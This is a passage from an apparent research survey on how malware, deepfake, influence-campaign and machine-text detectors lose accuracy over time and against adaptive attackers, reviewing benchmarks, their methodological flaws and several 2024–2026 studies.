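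Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) did both in *LAMDA*, using about a million AndroZoo apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. The malware belonged to 1,380 families, only ten of which appeared in every year up to 2024. For the second kind of measurement, they trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

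| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Good apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The starting score is slightly inflated. The held-out months were the last of each year, so the detector had already trained on apps from most of 2014 when it was tested on apps from December 2013.

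The later F1 scores are also hard to compare because the share of malware in the data changed. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of good and malicious apps, against the third *TESSERACT* rule, because they wanted the detectors to see as many kinds of malware as possible. But they couldn't find enough malware for 2017 or for 2023 to 2025. F1 dropped sharply from 2016 to 2017 and again from 2023 to 2024, and the smaller share of malware may explain part of both drops, since it would lower F1 even if the detector worked as well as before. It doesn't affect the share of malware missed, so the rise in that measure from under 2% to about half within three years of training reflects real decay.

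The decay is also uneven. F1 recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022, so a single yearly rate of loss would fit the data poorly. The same method lost much less on an older Android collection, where F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67 and then stayed about the same, at 0.68.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, compared the apps of each later year with those of 2013 and found that good apps had changed more than malware had. This counts against Haque and colleagues' suggestion that false alarms stayed low because good apps behave consistently over time. Good apps can probably change a great deal without coming to resemble the malware of 2013, which would also keep false alarms low. Either way, much of the drift in these collections is ordinary change in software that attackers did not cause.

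Kamol and colleagues also recorded what apps did when run and how their functions called one another. Combining this evidence with static features helped old detectors only somewhat. LightGBM trained on 2013 apps had an F1 of 0.36 on apps from 2018 to 2025 with static features alone, and 0.48 with the best combination. With 400 new labels a month, a separate active-learning method slowed the decay but did not stop it. It scored 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 on apps from 2018 to 2025.

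Outside Android, drift seems to be slower. Kan and colleagues found an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months for Windows programs and 0.97 over ten weeks for PDF files, though ten weeks is too short to show much about drift. The Windows figure may overstate the drift. It comes from EMBER, a public collection released in two parts, and accuracy dropped where the second part began, in January 2018. Minnei and colleagues point out that the compilers sampled the two parts differently, and according to Kan and colleagues, the compilers deliberately put more elusive malware into the second.

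### Newer files, and files that antivirus products missed

The successor to that collection, *EMBER2024* by Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), has 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. The files first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024, with the same number taken from every week. A detector trained on the first 52 weeks and tested on the next 12 caught 94.5% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, so a few weeks of drift had little effect on it.

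New malware families were harder to detect. The test weeks contained 2,709 files from 75 families that did not occur in the training data. Joyce and colleagues mixed these with the 303,000 good files in the test and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC). A perfect detector scores 1, and a guesser scores roughly the base rate, which is the share of files that are malicious. The detector scored 0.90, against 0.997 on the full test set. Some of that drop comes from the base rate, which fell from half to under 1%.

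The collection also has a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files. No antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged them at first, but at least five did on a rescan a month or more later. Mixed with the same good files, these gave a PR AUC of 0.57. The base rate was 2%, higher than for the new families, so the lower score must mean that these files were harder to detect. The ordinary AUC was still 0.95, which again shows that it is not very informative when bad items are rare.

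To get enough files, however, the compilers drew the challenge set from all 64 weeks, so many of the files date from the training period and the set is not a time-ordered test. They removed near-copies of challenge files from the training data only if both came from the same week, so a variant from a week earlier could still be there. The 0.57 may therefore overestimate performance on future evasive malware. The files were also chosen because other products had failed on them, which complicates any comparison with those products.

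### Language models and the first rule

Two papers from 2026 report detectors whose accuracy hardly falls on newer apps. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that judges an app partly by running it, without any training on labelled malware. Its accuracy stayed between 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021. Over the same years, CL-Malware, a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% to 62%. *MARD* (2026) reports that its own multi-agent system was also stable, but it measured CL-Malware's accuracy in 2021 at 71%. The difference between the two CL-Malware figures for 2021 shows how much these results depend on the sample and set-up.

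The first rule also covers a language model's training data. A model built in 2024 or later has probably read security reports about the malware of 2021, and perhaps some of the code. If these systems use such a model, they have been trained on information from the future, as they would be under a random split. The stability could still be genuine, because a system that reasons about what an app does may depend less on surface details that go out of date. Testing it on apps that first appeared after the language model's release would show whether it is. Moirae also missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, partly because some malicious behaviour starts only under conditions that a test run doesn't create.

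### What a replay leaves out

Even a careful time-ordered test trains the detector on labels that use later information. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped their collection at 2016 partly because VirusTotal's verdicts take about a year to settle. Someone who trained a detector in January 2015 would have had only the early verdicts on apps from late 2014. In EMBER2024, the final verdicts came 90 days or more after a file first appeared, yet the test period starts the day after the training period ends. The hardest cases are also mislabelled or missing, because the labels depend on antivirus products. Malware that none of these products ever detected is labelled benign, and most of these Android studies leave out apps that only one to three products flagged.

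A larger gap, also present in TREC's tests on date-ordered mail, is that old malware can't change in response to the detector under test. Malware developers did react to other detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), they often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, an Android trojan that escapes analysis by scrambling its manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Drebin reads that file, so a trick meant for other tools could make it less accurate too. But presumably nobody wrote malware to beat Drebin in particular, since it was a research system, like many of the TREC filters.

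These tests therefore measure how a detector decays when nobody is trying to evade it. If a large app store adopted Drebin, malware authors would have a reason to test against it and would drop the families it caught every time. A replay keeps sending those families for years and gives the detector credit for each one. Kan and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as an artificial worst case of drift, and argue that researchers should fix the errors of time and mix before measuring evasion. Their corrected scores are much closer to the truth than 0.99 was, but they are probably still too high for a detector in wide use.

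## Synthetic media detection tested on newer generators

A new image or video generator poses much the same problem as a new malware family, because nobody can train a detector on its output until it is in use. The Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest that Facebook ran with Microsoft, Amazon and other partners and finished in 2020, gave an early public sign of how badly detectors handle unfamiliar fakes. (A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has generated or altered to look genuine.) More than 2,000 entrants trained detectors on videos of paid actors, many with swapped faces, and checked their progress on a public test set. Facebook then scored the entries on hidden videos, some of which came from the internet. The best score was about 83% on the public set and about 65% on the hidden set.

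The hidden videos were about as old as the public ones, so drift can't explain much of that gap. Entrants could adjust their detectors to the public set by trial and error, and the hidden set contained kinds of video that the training data lacked. Later tests have also included unfamiliar material, and have added output from generators that did not exist when the developers trained their detectors.

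### Fakes that circulated in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* is an in-the-wild set, meaning its items were shared by people online rather than made in a laboratory. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. Some items came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service for journalists and, later, the public, and others from posts on X that users had flagged as manipulated. Someone had suspected every item of being fake, so even the genuine ones are harder to judge than ordinary media.

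The compilers ran nine open-source detectors on the set, three for each medium, and compared the results with those on the academic test sets the detectors' developers had used. They also retrained the nine on 60% of the new set and tested them on the other 40%, and they tested 22 commercial detectors. The table shows AUC.

| Medium | Open-source average, academic test sets | Open-source average, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* | Best open-source detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
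|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.997 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The reported fall in AUC between the first two columns is 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, each as a share of the detectors' earlier AUC. The audio detectors, for example, went from 0.997 to 0.513, a loss of 0.484, which is about 48% of 0.997. The same calculation gives 45% for images but only 41% for video, so the published 50% for video doesn't match the underlying scores.

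These percentages understate the loss, and they are not the share of fakes that the detectors missed. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that starts at 1 is no better than guessing once its AUC has fallen by half. The audio detectors lost 97% of their advantage over guessing, the image detectors 92% and the video detectors 89%.

Newer generators explain only part of this. Two of the video detectors were about 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, the method behind recent generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Retraining narrowed that gap to about 5%, as one would expect if the detectors hadn't seen such clips before. Other weaknesses had little to do with how new the generators were. Even after retraining, the audio detectors did 18% worse on clips with background music, and the video detectors did 35% worse on clips in which someone had altered an object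 or a place instead of a face. Forgers could have added music or altered objects and places in 2019, but the academic test sets mostly left out such clips.

The labels limit what we can learn from the scores. Seven people traced the items to their sources where they could and looked for signs of AI. They dropped any item they couldn't settle, which presumably removed some of the best fakes. When the team leader re-checked a tenth of the rest, the new labels differed from the originals for 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio and 9% of images. The team concluded that a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy, which no commercial product did. This is a rough target, because two people can agree on a label and both be wrong. If the source didn't settle whether a recording was fake, the team labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors also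 classified it as fake. The commercial detectors' strong audio results therefore partly measure how often they agree with each other.

### A simple detector, tuned properly

The image detectors gained least from retraining, and the compilers suggested that detection might need new kinds of model. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, three graduate students at Georgia Tech, found a simpler solution using one of the most basic detectors in the comparison. It adds a small classifier, which labels images "real" or "fake", to a general-purpose model already trained on many ordinary pictures. In the original comparison, this detector reached 63% accuracy after retraining by labelling nearly every image fake. Labelling every image fake would have scored about 61%, the share of images that were fake.

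Castaneda and colleagues tried several general-purpose models and retrained the whole network instead of only the added classifier. They also adjusted the learning rate and randomly cropped the training images to add variety. Two versions reached 81% accuracy and a third 79%, against 82% for the best commercial detector. The test had 789 images, so sampling error alone could account for the one-point gap. Their best detector could catch more than 30% of the fakes without flagging any genuine image, but the test included only about 300 genuine images, so the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1%.

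Much of the reported gap between open-source and commercial image detectors therefore came from poor tuning. But the 81% does not show that the detector would work on new generators, because it trained on 1,161 images from the same collection as the test images, gathered in the same year and labelled by the same team. The companies had never seen any of them. The detector's score is closer to what an operator would get just after an update. Similarly, in the malware studies, old detectors recovered most of their accuracy once trained on recent examples.

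### Generators in order of release

Researchers can measure the effect of new generators more directly by sorting them by release date, much as Pendlebury and colleagues sorted Android apps. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) does this for 36 image generators released between March 2017 and August 2024, with 5,000 images from each and an equal number of real photographs.

The generators are sorted by date into nine groups of four. A detector first trains on the oldest group and is tested on the next. It then trains on both groups and is tested on the third, and so on up to the newest group, which makes eight tests on generators that were not in its training data. The main score is the average AUC over the eight tests. Before each test, the software compresses, blurs, resizes or crops the images to imitate what happens to pictures on social media.

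The best baseline, a large general-purpose model called DINOv2 with all its weights retrained, averaged an AUC of 0.942 and an accuracy of 84%. A much smaller model, ResNet-50, averaged 0.818 and 73%. Retraining a detector's whole network worked better than retraining only its last layer, as in Castaneda and colleagues' tests.

Scores dropped twice in ways these averages don't show. Most of the early generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. Diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step, later replaced them. Scores dipped when the test first included early diffusion systems from late 2021, such as Glide and Latent Diffusion. They fell much further when detectors trained on everything up to June 2022 were tested on Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF. In between, detectors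 usually still worked on the next group of generators, because new generators tend to leave traces like those of their predecessors. Most of the decline came when generators changed their basic method, and little came from the passage of time alone. A detector's average over the past few years is therefore a poor predictor of its score in the year of the next such change.

*AI-GenBench* only partly satisfies the first of the malware researchers' three rules. The fakes are in date order, but DINOv2 came out in 2023 and, like the language models that judged apps, had learned from data newer than many of the test items. The early scores are therefore probably too high. The real photographs break the second rule because they come from four older collections and don't change over time. A detector might separate old photographs from new images partly by camera quality or file history. Half of the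 test images are fake, a far higher share than most operators see.

In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025), Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues used the same sequence of tests to study what helps a detector work on future generators. They argue that results often depend less on a detector's central idea than on details such as how its developers prepare the images and how long they train it. If so, a new method that beats an old one by a few points may just have had more careful training.

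### Two results from 2026 that seem to conflict

Community Notes is a feature of X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) used it to collect 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that appeared to be AI-generated, and the same number of real photographs that users had posted with false captions, matched by year. They then ran six detectors without further training: three specialist detectors and three general AI models that they asked whether an image was real. The table shows the share of AI images caught by each of the four detectors for which they give figures from both ends of the period.

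| Detector | Type | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | Specialist | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free | Specialist | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 | General AI model | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General AI model | 61.1% | 45.7% |

False positive rates stayed roughly level, so the detectors weren't simply becoming more cautious. The rates were also high, between 15% and 31% throughout the period. By late 2025 RINE flagged about 39% of the fakes and 31% of the real photographs, for an accuracy of 54%. A platform could not rely on such a detector alone to make decisions.

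The exact size of the decline is uncertain. The general AI models may have been trained on some of the older images, which would inflate their early scores. Chrysidis and colleagues tested Gemma 3 on images it had helped to label. Its labels for AI images matched manual ones 91% of the time, and it had the text of the note only when labelling, but a model may still find images easier when it helped to choose them. The sample also includes only fakes that somebody noticed. Note writers increasingly cite chatbots' verdicts as evidence, so the later images may lean towards those that AI tools can recognise, in which case the true decline would be steeper. None of these problems is likely to explain RINE's loss of almost half its catch rate.

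*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for a detector called FOX. It had an average AUC of 0.934 on 14 generators released after December 2024, including Midjourney 7, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. The best of the four rival methods the team retrained on the same data averaged 0.888.

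Giakoumoglou and colleagues saved several versions of FOX during training and kept the one that did best on Chameleon, a separate set of images that had been public since December 2024. That date puts no limit on the age of the training images. FOX also builds on DINOv3, a general-purpose model from 2025. FOX's result shows that a detector can do well on generators missing from its training data, but not how a detector finished in December 2024 would have done over the following year and a half.

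FOX also had a failure that its average doesn't show. Its AUC was 0.999 on images from FLUX.1, a generator released in August 2024, but 0.536, close to guessing, on images from FLUX.2 Klein, a newer model from the same company. An average gives every generator equal weight, even though someone who wants to deceive people can choose one whose images the detector misses.

Both studies tested B-Free and RINE as their developers had released them. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' main test of 14 generators, old and new, B-Free had an average AUC of 0.933. In the Community Notes study, it caught 42% of AI images by late 2025. Part of the difference probably comes from the images. Images posted on X have often been through several rounds of compression, resizing and screenshots, and people chose them because they looked convincing, while laboratory images mostly come straight from the generator.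 B-Free also did worse on the newest generators in the laboratory, with an AUC of 0.731 on GPT-Image-2.

The measures also differ. AUC does not depend on where the operator sets the threshold, whereas Chrysidis and colleagues had to use the thresholds that came with the detectors. On images from Adobe's Firefly, FOX had an AUC of 0.90 but an accuracy of only 58.7% at the standard threshold. It usually scored fakes higher than photographs, but still misclassified many images because the threshold was poorly placed. An operator could correct the threshold for a known generator, but not easily for one that has just come out.

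Detectors that nobody updates perform much worse on the images people actually post, but better general-purpose models and better training data recover much of the loss in the laboratory. The studies therefore don't show that detectors simply stop working on new generators. RINE's average AUC on the 14 generators rose from 0.638 to 0.879 when Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained it on FOX's data. Neither study tested the retrained detectors on the Community Notes images, which would be the most useful next test.

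### A detector trained through a continuing contest

Retraining requires a steady supply of new fakes, and BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection, gets them through a contest. Miyachi and Uys (2026), who work there, describe the system in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*. The contest runs on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. Some participants submit AI-generated images and videos, and they earn extra when these fool the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and whoever submits the best one in each round gets the whole reward for that medium. BitMind then extends the winning detectors, trains them further and releases a dated version.

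To measure progress, Miyachi and Uys ran three dated versions on one fixed set of 25,099 images.

| Version | AUC on images |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 |

The video detector's score on a fixed set of videos rose from 0.864 for the November version to 0.904 for January's and 0.936 for April's, so the newer versions were better at detecting those fakes. But the fakes came from generators missing from the November version's training data, while the later versions had trained on other images or videos from the same generator families. The rise shows that regular retraining helps a detector catch up with existing generators, but not how the April version would handle a generator from May.

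Miyachi and Uys also ran the April versions of the detectors on fakes that contest participants had produced in late June and early July. At the standard threshold, the image detector caught 92% of 16,068 images and the video detector caught 80% of 17,039 clips. This is a true time-ordered test, but it spans only three weeks and some of the generators may not have been new. It also included no genuine items, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

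The results on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* are less encouraging. BitMind's video detector had an AUC of 0.822, a little above the best commercial score of 0.79 from 2024. With its threshold set to flag at most 1% of genuine clips, it would catch only 24% of the fakes. If one video in a hundred were fake, about one alarm in five would be right. The image detector caught 58% of fakes at the same false positive rate. The 24% is imprecise because the set has only 429 genuine clips, so the threshold depends on the four or so that scored highest. Even so, the video detector missed most of the fakes at that threshold, although it dates from 2026 and they date from 2024.

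The same company's detectors did much better on fixed laboratory sets. Its image detector had an AUC of 0.995 on the *AI-GenBench* images, with the images in no date order, and its face-video detector scored 0.947 on a sample from the old Deepfake Detection Challenge. By 2026, high scores on these sets are a poor guide to how well a detector will do on videos that people have shared online.

BitMind tested its own product and took its rivals' scores from published papers instead of running their detectors. The test is more credible because Miyachi and Uys published the testing software, checked several benchmarks for overlap with the training data, and reported the 24% themselves. They also cite an independent audit of public detection tools, including BitMind's, that found low catch rates in practice. But the detector's weights are private, so nobody outside the company can check how the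 three dated versions compare.

An outside tester would help, and governments have begun to show interest. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would develop an evaluation framework for deepfake detectors with Microsoft, academics and other experts. It planned to test detectors against realistic threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse, identify their weaknesses, and use the findings to set expectations for industry. The benchmarks above sort fakes by generator or medium, so tests organised by type of crime would fill a gap. Microsoft has some stake in the results because it offers image generators itself, so it matters who chooses the test items and who sees them in advance.

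### People as detectors

People also have to judge whether media are genuine, and their accuracy roughly measures how convincing the fakes are. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on an even mix of real and AI-generated images.

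Newer generators seem to have made AI images harder for people to distinguish from real ones. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports a survey that the research company repeated over three years. The share of respondents who identified at least 70% of the images correctly fell from 25% in June 2023 to 10% in October 2024 and 9% in 2025. The share who felt confident or extremely confident of telling the difference rose from 31% in 2023 to 42% in the latest survey.

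People don't get updates every few months as software does, so they are closer to a fixed detector than most products are. A fall in their accuracy is therefore fairly direct evidence that the fakes have improved, though not perfect evidence, because studies choose their images differently. In December 2025, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reported an average accuracy of 54% for 165 people, but Pavão had deliberately picked 120 difficult images, some real and some made with Midjourney. Mila, the Quebec AI institute, found in *Unmasking deepfakes with AI* that people recognised fakes from modern generators about half the time. That figure covers only fake images, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy on a mixture of real and fake images, and it also depends on how readily people call something fake.

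A score near 50% means that the people tested could barely tell fakes from photographs, but software may still be able to. The detectors above often did better than people, although on different images. A natural talent for recognising faces doesn't make people reliable judges of how well they spot fakes. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that researchers there and at UNSW Sydney tested 125 people, 36 of them exceptionally good at recognising faces, and found that participants were overconfident about spotting AI faces.

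Training does help people spot AI faces. Amy Dawel, a psychologist at the same university, led a 2026 study that taught people to judge faces by six overall qualities. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Participants became almost twice as accurate, according to Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*, so they can't have started much above 50%. In Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel argues that the training is worthwhile because algorithms' decisions are hard to explain and recent tests have exposed serious weaknesses in the algorithms.

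A catch rate alone can mislead here too, because people who learn to be suspicious may start to reject genuine faces. In 2024 researchers measured both kinds of error by giving 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on signs of AI generation and collecting 2,544 judgements from before and after it. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from real images, which the analysts identified correctly 14.2 points more often. If the test had equal numbers of real and fake images, the gain on fakes was only about 4 points. The lesson mainly made analysts less likely to suspect genuine pictures, which is useful in their work but would help less against a scammer.

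How long the benefit lasts is less clear. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a short training programme that was still effective 20 days later. That tests how well people remember the training, but generators can also change within a few months. Earlier courses taught people to look for misshapen ears or mismatched earrings, which newer generators seldom produce, so Dawel's team taught people to look at overall qualities such as blandness. Generators learn from millions of faces and produce something close to a typical one, so blandness may outlast any particular glitch. But a company could train its generator to make odder faces, and fraudsters can already pick the least bland picture out of a hundred. To find out whether the training keeps working, researchers would have to train people now and test them on faces from generators released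 a year later.

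## Tests in which the opponent responds to the detector

Nearly all the test items described so far came from people who were not trying to beat the detector being tested. BitMind's contest is an exception, because it pays participants extra for images that fool its current detectors. Measuring adaptation requires an attacker who can react to the detector. Testers arrange this in three ways, listed here from least to most realistic.

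- In a **frozen-attacker test**, the attackers make their items in advance and every detector faces the same ones. The items may be evasive, but whoever made them had some other detector in mind, or none. Dalvi and colleagues' adjusted spam filter faced such an opponent, a spammer who kept rewriting mail to beat the original filter.
- In a **re-attack test**, the tester freezes the detector and lets a fresh attacker adapt to it with a stated budget. Dalvi and colleagues' attack on naive Bayes was a test of this kind.
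- In an **alternating contest**, both sides update in turn. This is closest to real conditions, because real defenders retrain as well.

The result of any of these tests depends on rules that the tester has to set beforehand.

| What to fix | Frozen attacker | Re-attack test | Alternating contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Which detector, if any, the attacker had studied | Whether the attacker sees verdicts, scores or the detector's code | What each side learns about the other after a round |
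| Budget | Effort spent on making the items | Training time or money, equal for every detector | Time and money for each side in each round |
| Number of tries | Usually one per item | How many items the detector will judge | How many entries a team may submit per round |
| Success | A miss on an item that still does its job | The same, and whether one miss is enough | The same rule in every round |

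### Realistic rules for the attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that many published tests set these rules badly. They found much the same rules in well over fifty papers on defending machine-learning systems against deliberately misleading inputs. The attacker receives a randomly chosen item and may change it only slightly, often too little for a person to notice. They searched for a real product whose attackers would have to obey that limit and found none. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over.

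"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" argues that a tester should start from a real system and ask what its attackers want, what they know, what they can submit and who moves first. Spammers and malware authors can submit anything that still carries its payload, such as a new advertisement written from scratch or a different program that steals the same data. A test that only changes a few features of an old malicious file therefore gives the attacker too little freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must instead keep the match enjoyable to watch, though viewers will put up with obvious cropping.

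The order of moves matters because an attacker who ignores the detector always produces the same kind of item, which the defender can collect and train on. A test against such an attacker therefore favours any detector whose developers have already seen similar attacks.

The number of tries can matter as much as the catch rate. If each try has an independent chance *p* of getting through, then

chance of at least one success in *n* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

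Against a detector that catches 99% of attacks, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 99% chance in 500. That is a serious weakness if one success is enough and failed attempts have no consequences. It matters much less if the defender blocks the attacker after the first failure, as Gilmer and colleagues suggest a social media site might do with someone who uploads banned images.

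They also showed that an attacker may need only a few tries. They tested the best available defence for a system that reads handwritten digits. The defence had withstood many attempts to fool the system with small changes. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled the system after a median of six tries, and this required no knowledge of how it worked. If the tries were independent, each would have about an 11% chance of success.

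A weak attack can also make a detector look strong. An attacker with more knowledge or freedom can always copy one with less, so the stronger attacker should never do worse. When it does worse in a test, which Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion", its attack probably got stuck before finding the best move. They cite re-examinations that found 18 published defences to be weaker than first reported. A high miss rate in a re-attack test is therefore firm evidence of a weakness in the detector, but a low one may only mean that the attack was weak.

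### A re-attack test on fake accounts

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, ran a re-attack test on detectors of state-backed influence campaigns, in which governments run networks of social media accounts that pose as ordinary users. The data came from 20 campaigns that Twitter removed and archived between 2018 and 2021. Twelve were for training and eight for later testing, alongside real users matched by topic and activity level.

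The attacker in the test is a program that runs one account. Before each post it chooses an emotion, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, and a separate language model then writes the text. The detector reads the account's posts one at a time and decides after each whether to flag the account, clear it or keep watching. The attacker sees the posting history and whether the detector is still watching, but not the detector's scores or threshold. It succeeds if the detector clears the account or reaches the end without flagging it.

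Tian and Rizoiu compared four detectors:

- The static detector trained only on the twelve archived campaigns.
- The single-opponent detector trained in alternation with one kind of attacker, which had already practised against a different detector.
- The random-order detector trained against ten simulated attackers, most of which had themselves adapted to a detector.
- The fully co-trained detector met the same ten attackers, ordered from easiest to hardest to catch.

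They then froze each detector and trained three new attackers against it for 100 rounds. One attacker started by imitating the archived accounts, another had first learned to attract reactions from readers, and the third had practised evading a separate detector. The table gives the highest miss rate among the three, averaged over five runs.

| Detector | F1 on familiar campaigns | False alarms | Worst miss rate, earlier attackers | Worst miss rate, new attackers |
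|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.90 | 12% | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Single opponent | 0.85 | 13% | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Random order | 0.89 | 11% | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Fully co-trained | 0.91 | 10% | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The static and fully co-trained detectors perform almost equally on familiar campaigns. Against an attacker that can adapt, the static detector misses 81% of the accounts and the co-trained one misses 23%. Tests with the earlier attackers, which did not adapt to the detector under test, ranked the four detectors in the same order but showed only about half of that gap.

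The co-trained detector had the lowest false alarm rate of the four, so its low miss rate did not come from flagging more ordinary users. Re-attacking a frozen detector can't change the false alarm rate, because ordinary users don't react to the detector. Still, a 10% false alarm rate is high for a platform. If one account in a hundred belonged to a campaign, only about one flag in 14 would be right.

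The choice of attackers also affects the ranking. The single-opponent detector missed 31% of accounts run by a new attacker of the kind it had trained against, while the random-order detector missed 34%. But the single-opponent detector missed 64% when the attacker had started from imitation, so a test using only the first kind of attacker would have ranked the two detectors the wrong way round.

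A determined operator would probably exceed the 23%. The new attackers began from the same three starting points as the co-trained detector's training opponents and had the same three choices to make before each post. They could not, for instance, spread a campaign over many accounts that each did very little.

There is also a sign of hardness inversion. Unlike the attackers that had practised evasion, the imitating attackers were penalised for straying from the behaviour of real campaigns, yet they did twice as well against the single-opponent detector. The unpenalised attackers could in principle have found the same strategy, so 100 rounds were evidently not enough for them to find the best attack.

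The test is harsher than real life in one way, because all the new attackers tried only to avoid detection, while a real operator also wants an audience. When Tian and Rizoiu rewarded simulated attackers for both, the attackers' survival improved by 3 to 12 percentage points less than when they were rewarded for evasion alone. When rewarded only for reactions, two of the three kinds of attacker became easier to catch than before, because they learned the fast, emotional retweeting that had exposed the archived campaigns.

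The attack budget, counted in rounds, is harder to interpret. The quickest attacker needed about 14 rounds before the static detector missed more than half of its accounts, and no attacker reached that miss rate against the co-trained detector in 100 rounds. But Tian and Rizoiu measured this on a separate validation set, and three attackers that passed a 50% miss rate there had final miss rates of only 34% to 41%. The number of rounds also doesn't show what an operator would lose in practice. Each round uses up a batch of simulated accounts, and a real operator would lose every flagged account.

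Tian and Rizoiu re-attacked only their own four detectors, so it is unknown how IOHunter, the strongest rival in their comparison, would perform against an attacker trained to beat it. IOHunter, a published system, scored 0.92 on familiar campaigns and 0.79 on campaigns by unfamiliar governments, close to the co-trained detector's 0.91 and 0.81.

### NIST's contest between generators and detectors

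*Whetstones* (Luo, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a laboratory where adaptive malware and the defences against it take turns changing on an isolated network of virtual machines. The detector caught the malware 93% of the time, with a false positive rate of 3.84%.

Contests between people are slower but bring in attackers whom the detector's developers did not design. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that NIST, the host of the TREC spam tests, launched in April 2024. Generator teams built systems that read about 25 news articles on a topic and summarised them in at most 250 words. Detector teams, which NIST calls discriminators, received a mixture of these summaries and human-written ones, but not the articles. They scored each summary from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be machine-written.

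Although 172 organisations and individuals registered, only six generator teams and eleven detector teams took part. In the first round, NIST tested the detectors on summaries it had made with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It then added the generator teams' work in two steps.

| Detector round | Machine summaries | Human summaries | New machine text | Detector teams | Detector entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
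| 1 | 64 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, run by NIST | 11 | 50 |
| 2 | 430 | 100 | 27 entries from six generator teams | 8 | 137 |
| 3 | 1,503 | 180 | 21 entries from three generator teams | 6 | 161, including one from NIST |

For rounds 2 and 3, Iyer and colleagues made a table with a row for each detector entry and a column for each generator entry. Each cell gives the AUC for that pair, or is blank if the same team made both. Round 2 had 137 rows and 29 columns, or nearly 4,000 cells.

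The AUC ranged from 0.34 to 1 in round 1 and from 0.008 to 1 in round 3. The 0.008 means that one detector almost always rated a particular generator's summaries as more human than the human-written ones. Reversing its scores would have made it a nearly perfect detector for that generator.

The table also shows that a detector can be nearly perfect against some generators and no better than chance against others in the same round. One round-3 detector had an AUC of 0.997 against seven generator entries and 0.497 against four others. One team made all seven of the easy generators and two of the four hard ones. Another detector had an AUC of at least 0.997 against 26 generators. Iyer and colleagues concluded that some generators could deceive most detectors and that some detectors could catch almost every generator.

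NIST also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a detector's score and the correct answer, which is 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. Iyer and colleagues calculated it separately for machine and human texts, which can reveal errors that don't affect AUC. For example, a detector that gives every human text 0.8 and every machine text 0.9 has a perfect AUC, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would label every human text as machine-written. Several round-1 entries had a Brier score above 0.25 on human texts. Another gave almost every summary a score near zero, so it got the worst possible Brier score, 1, on GPT-3.5's summaries.

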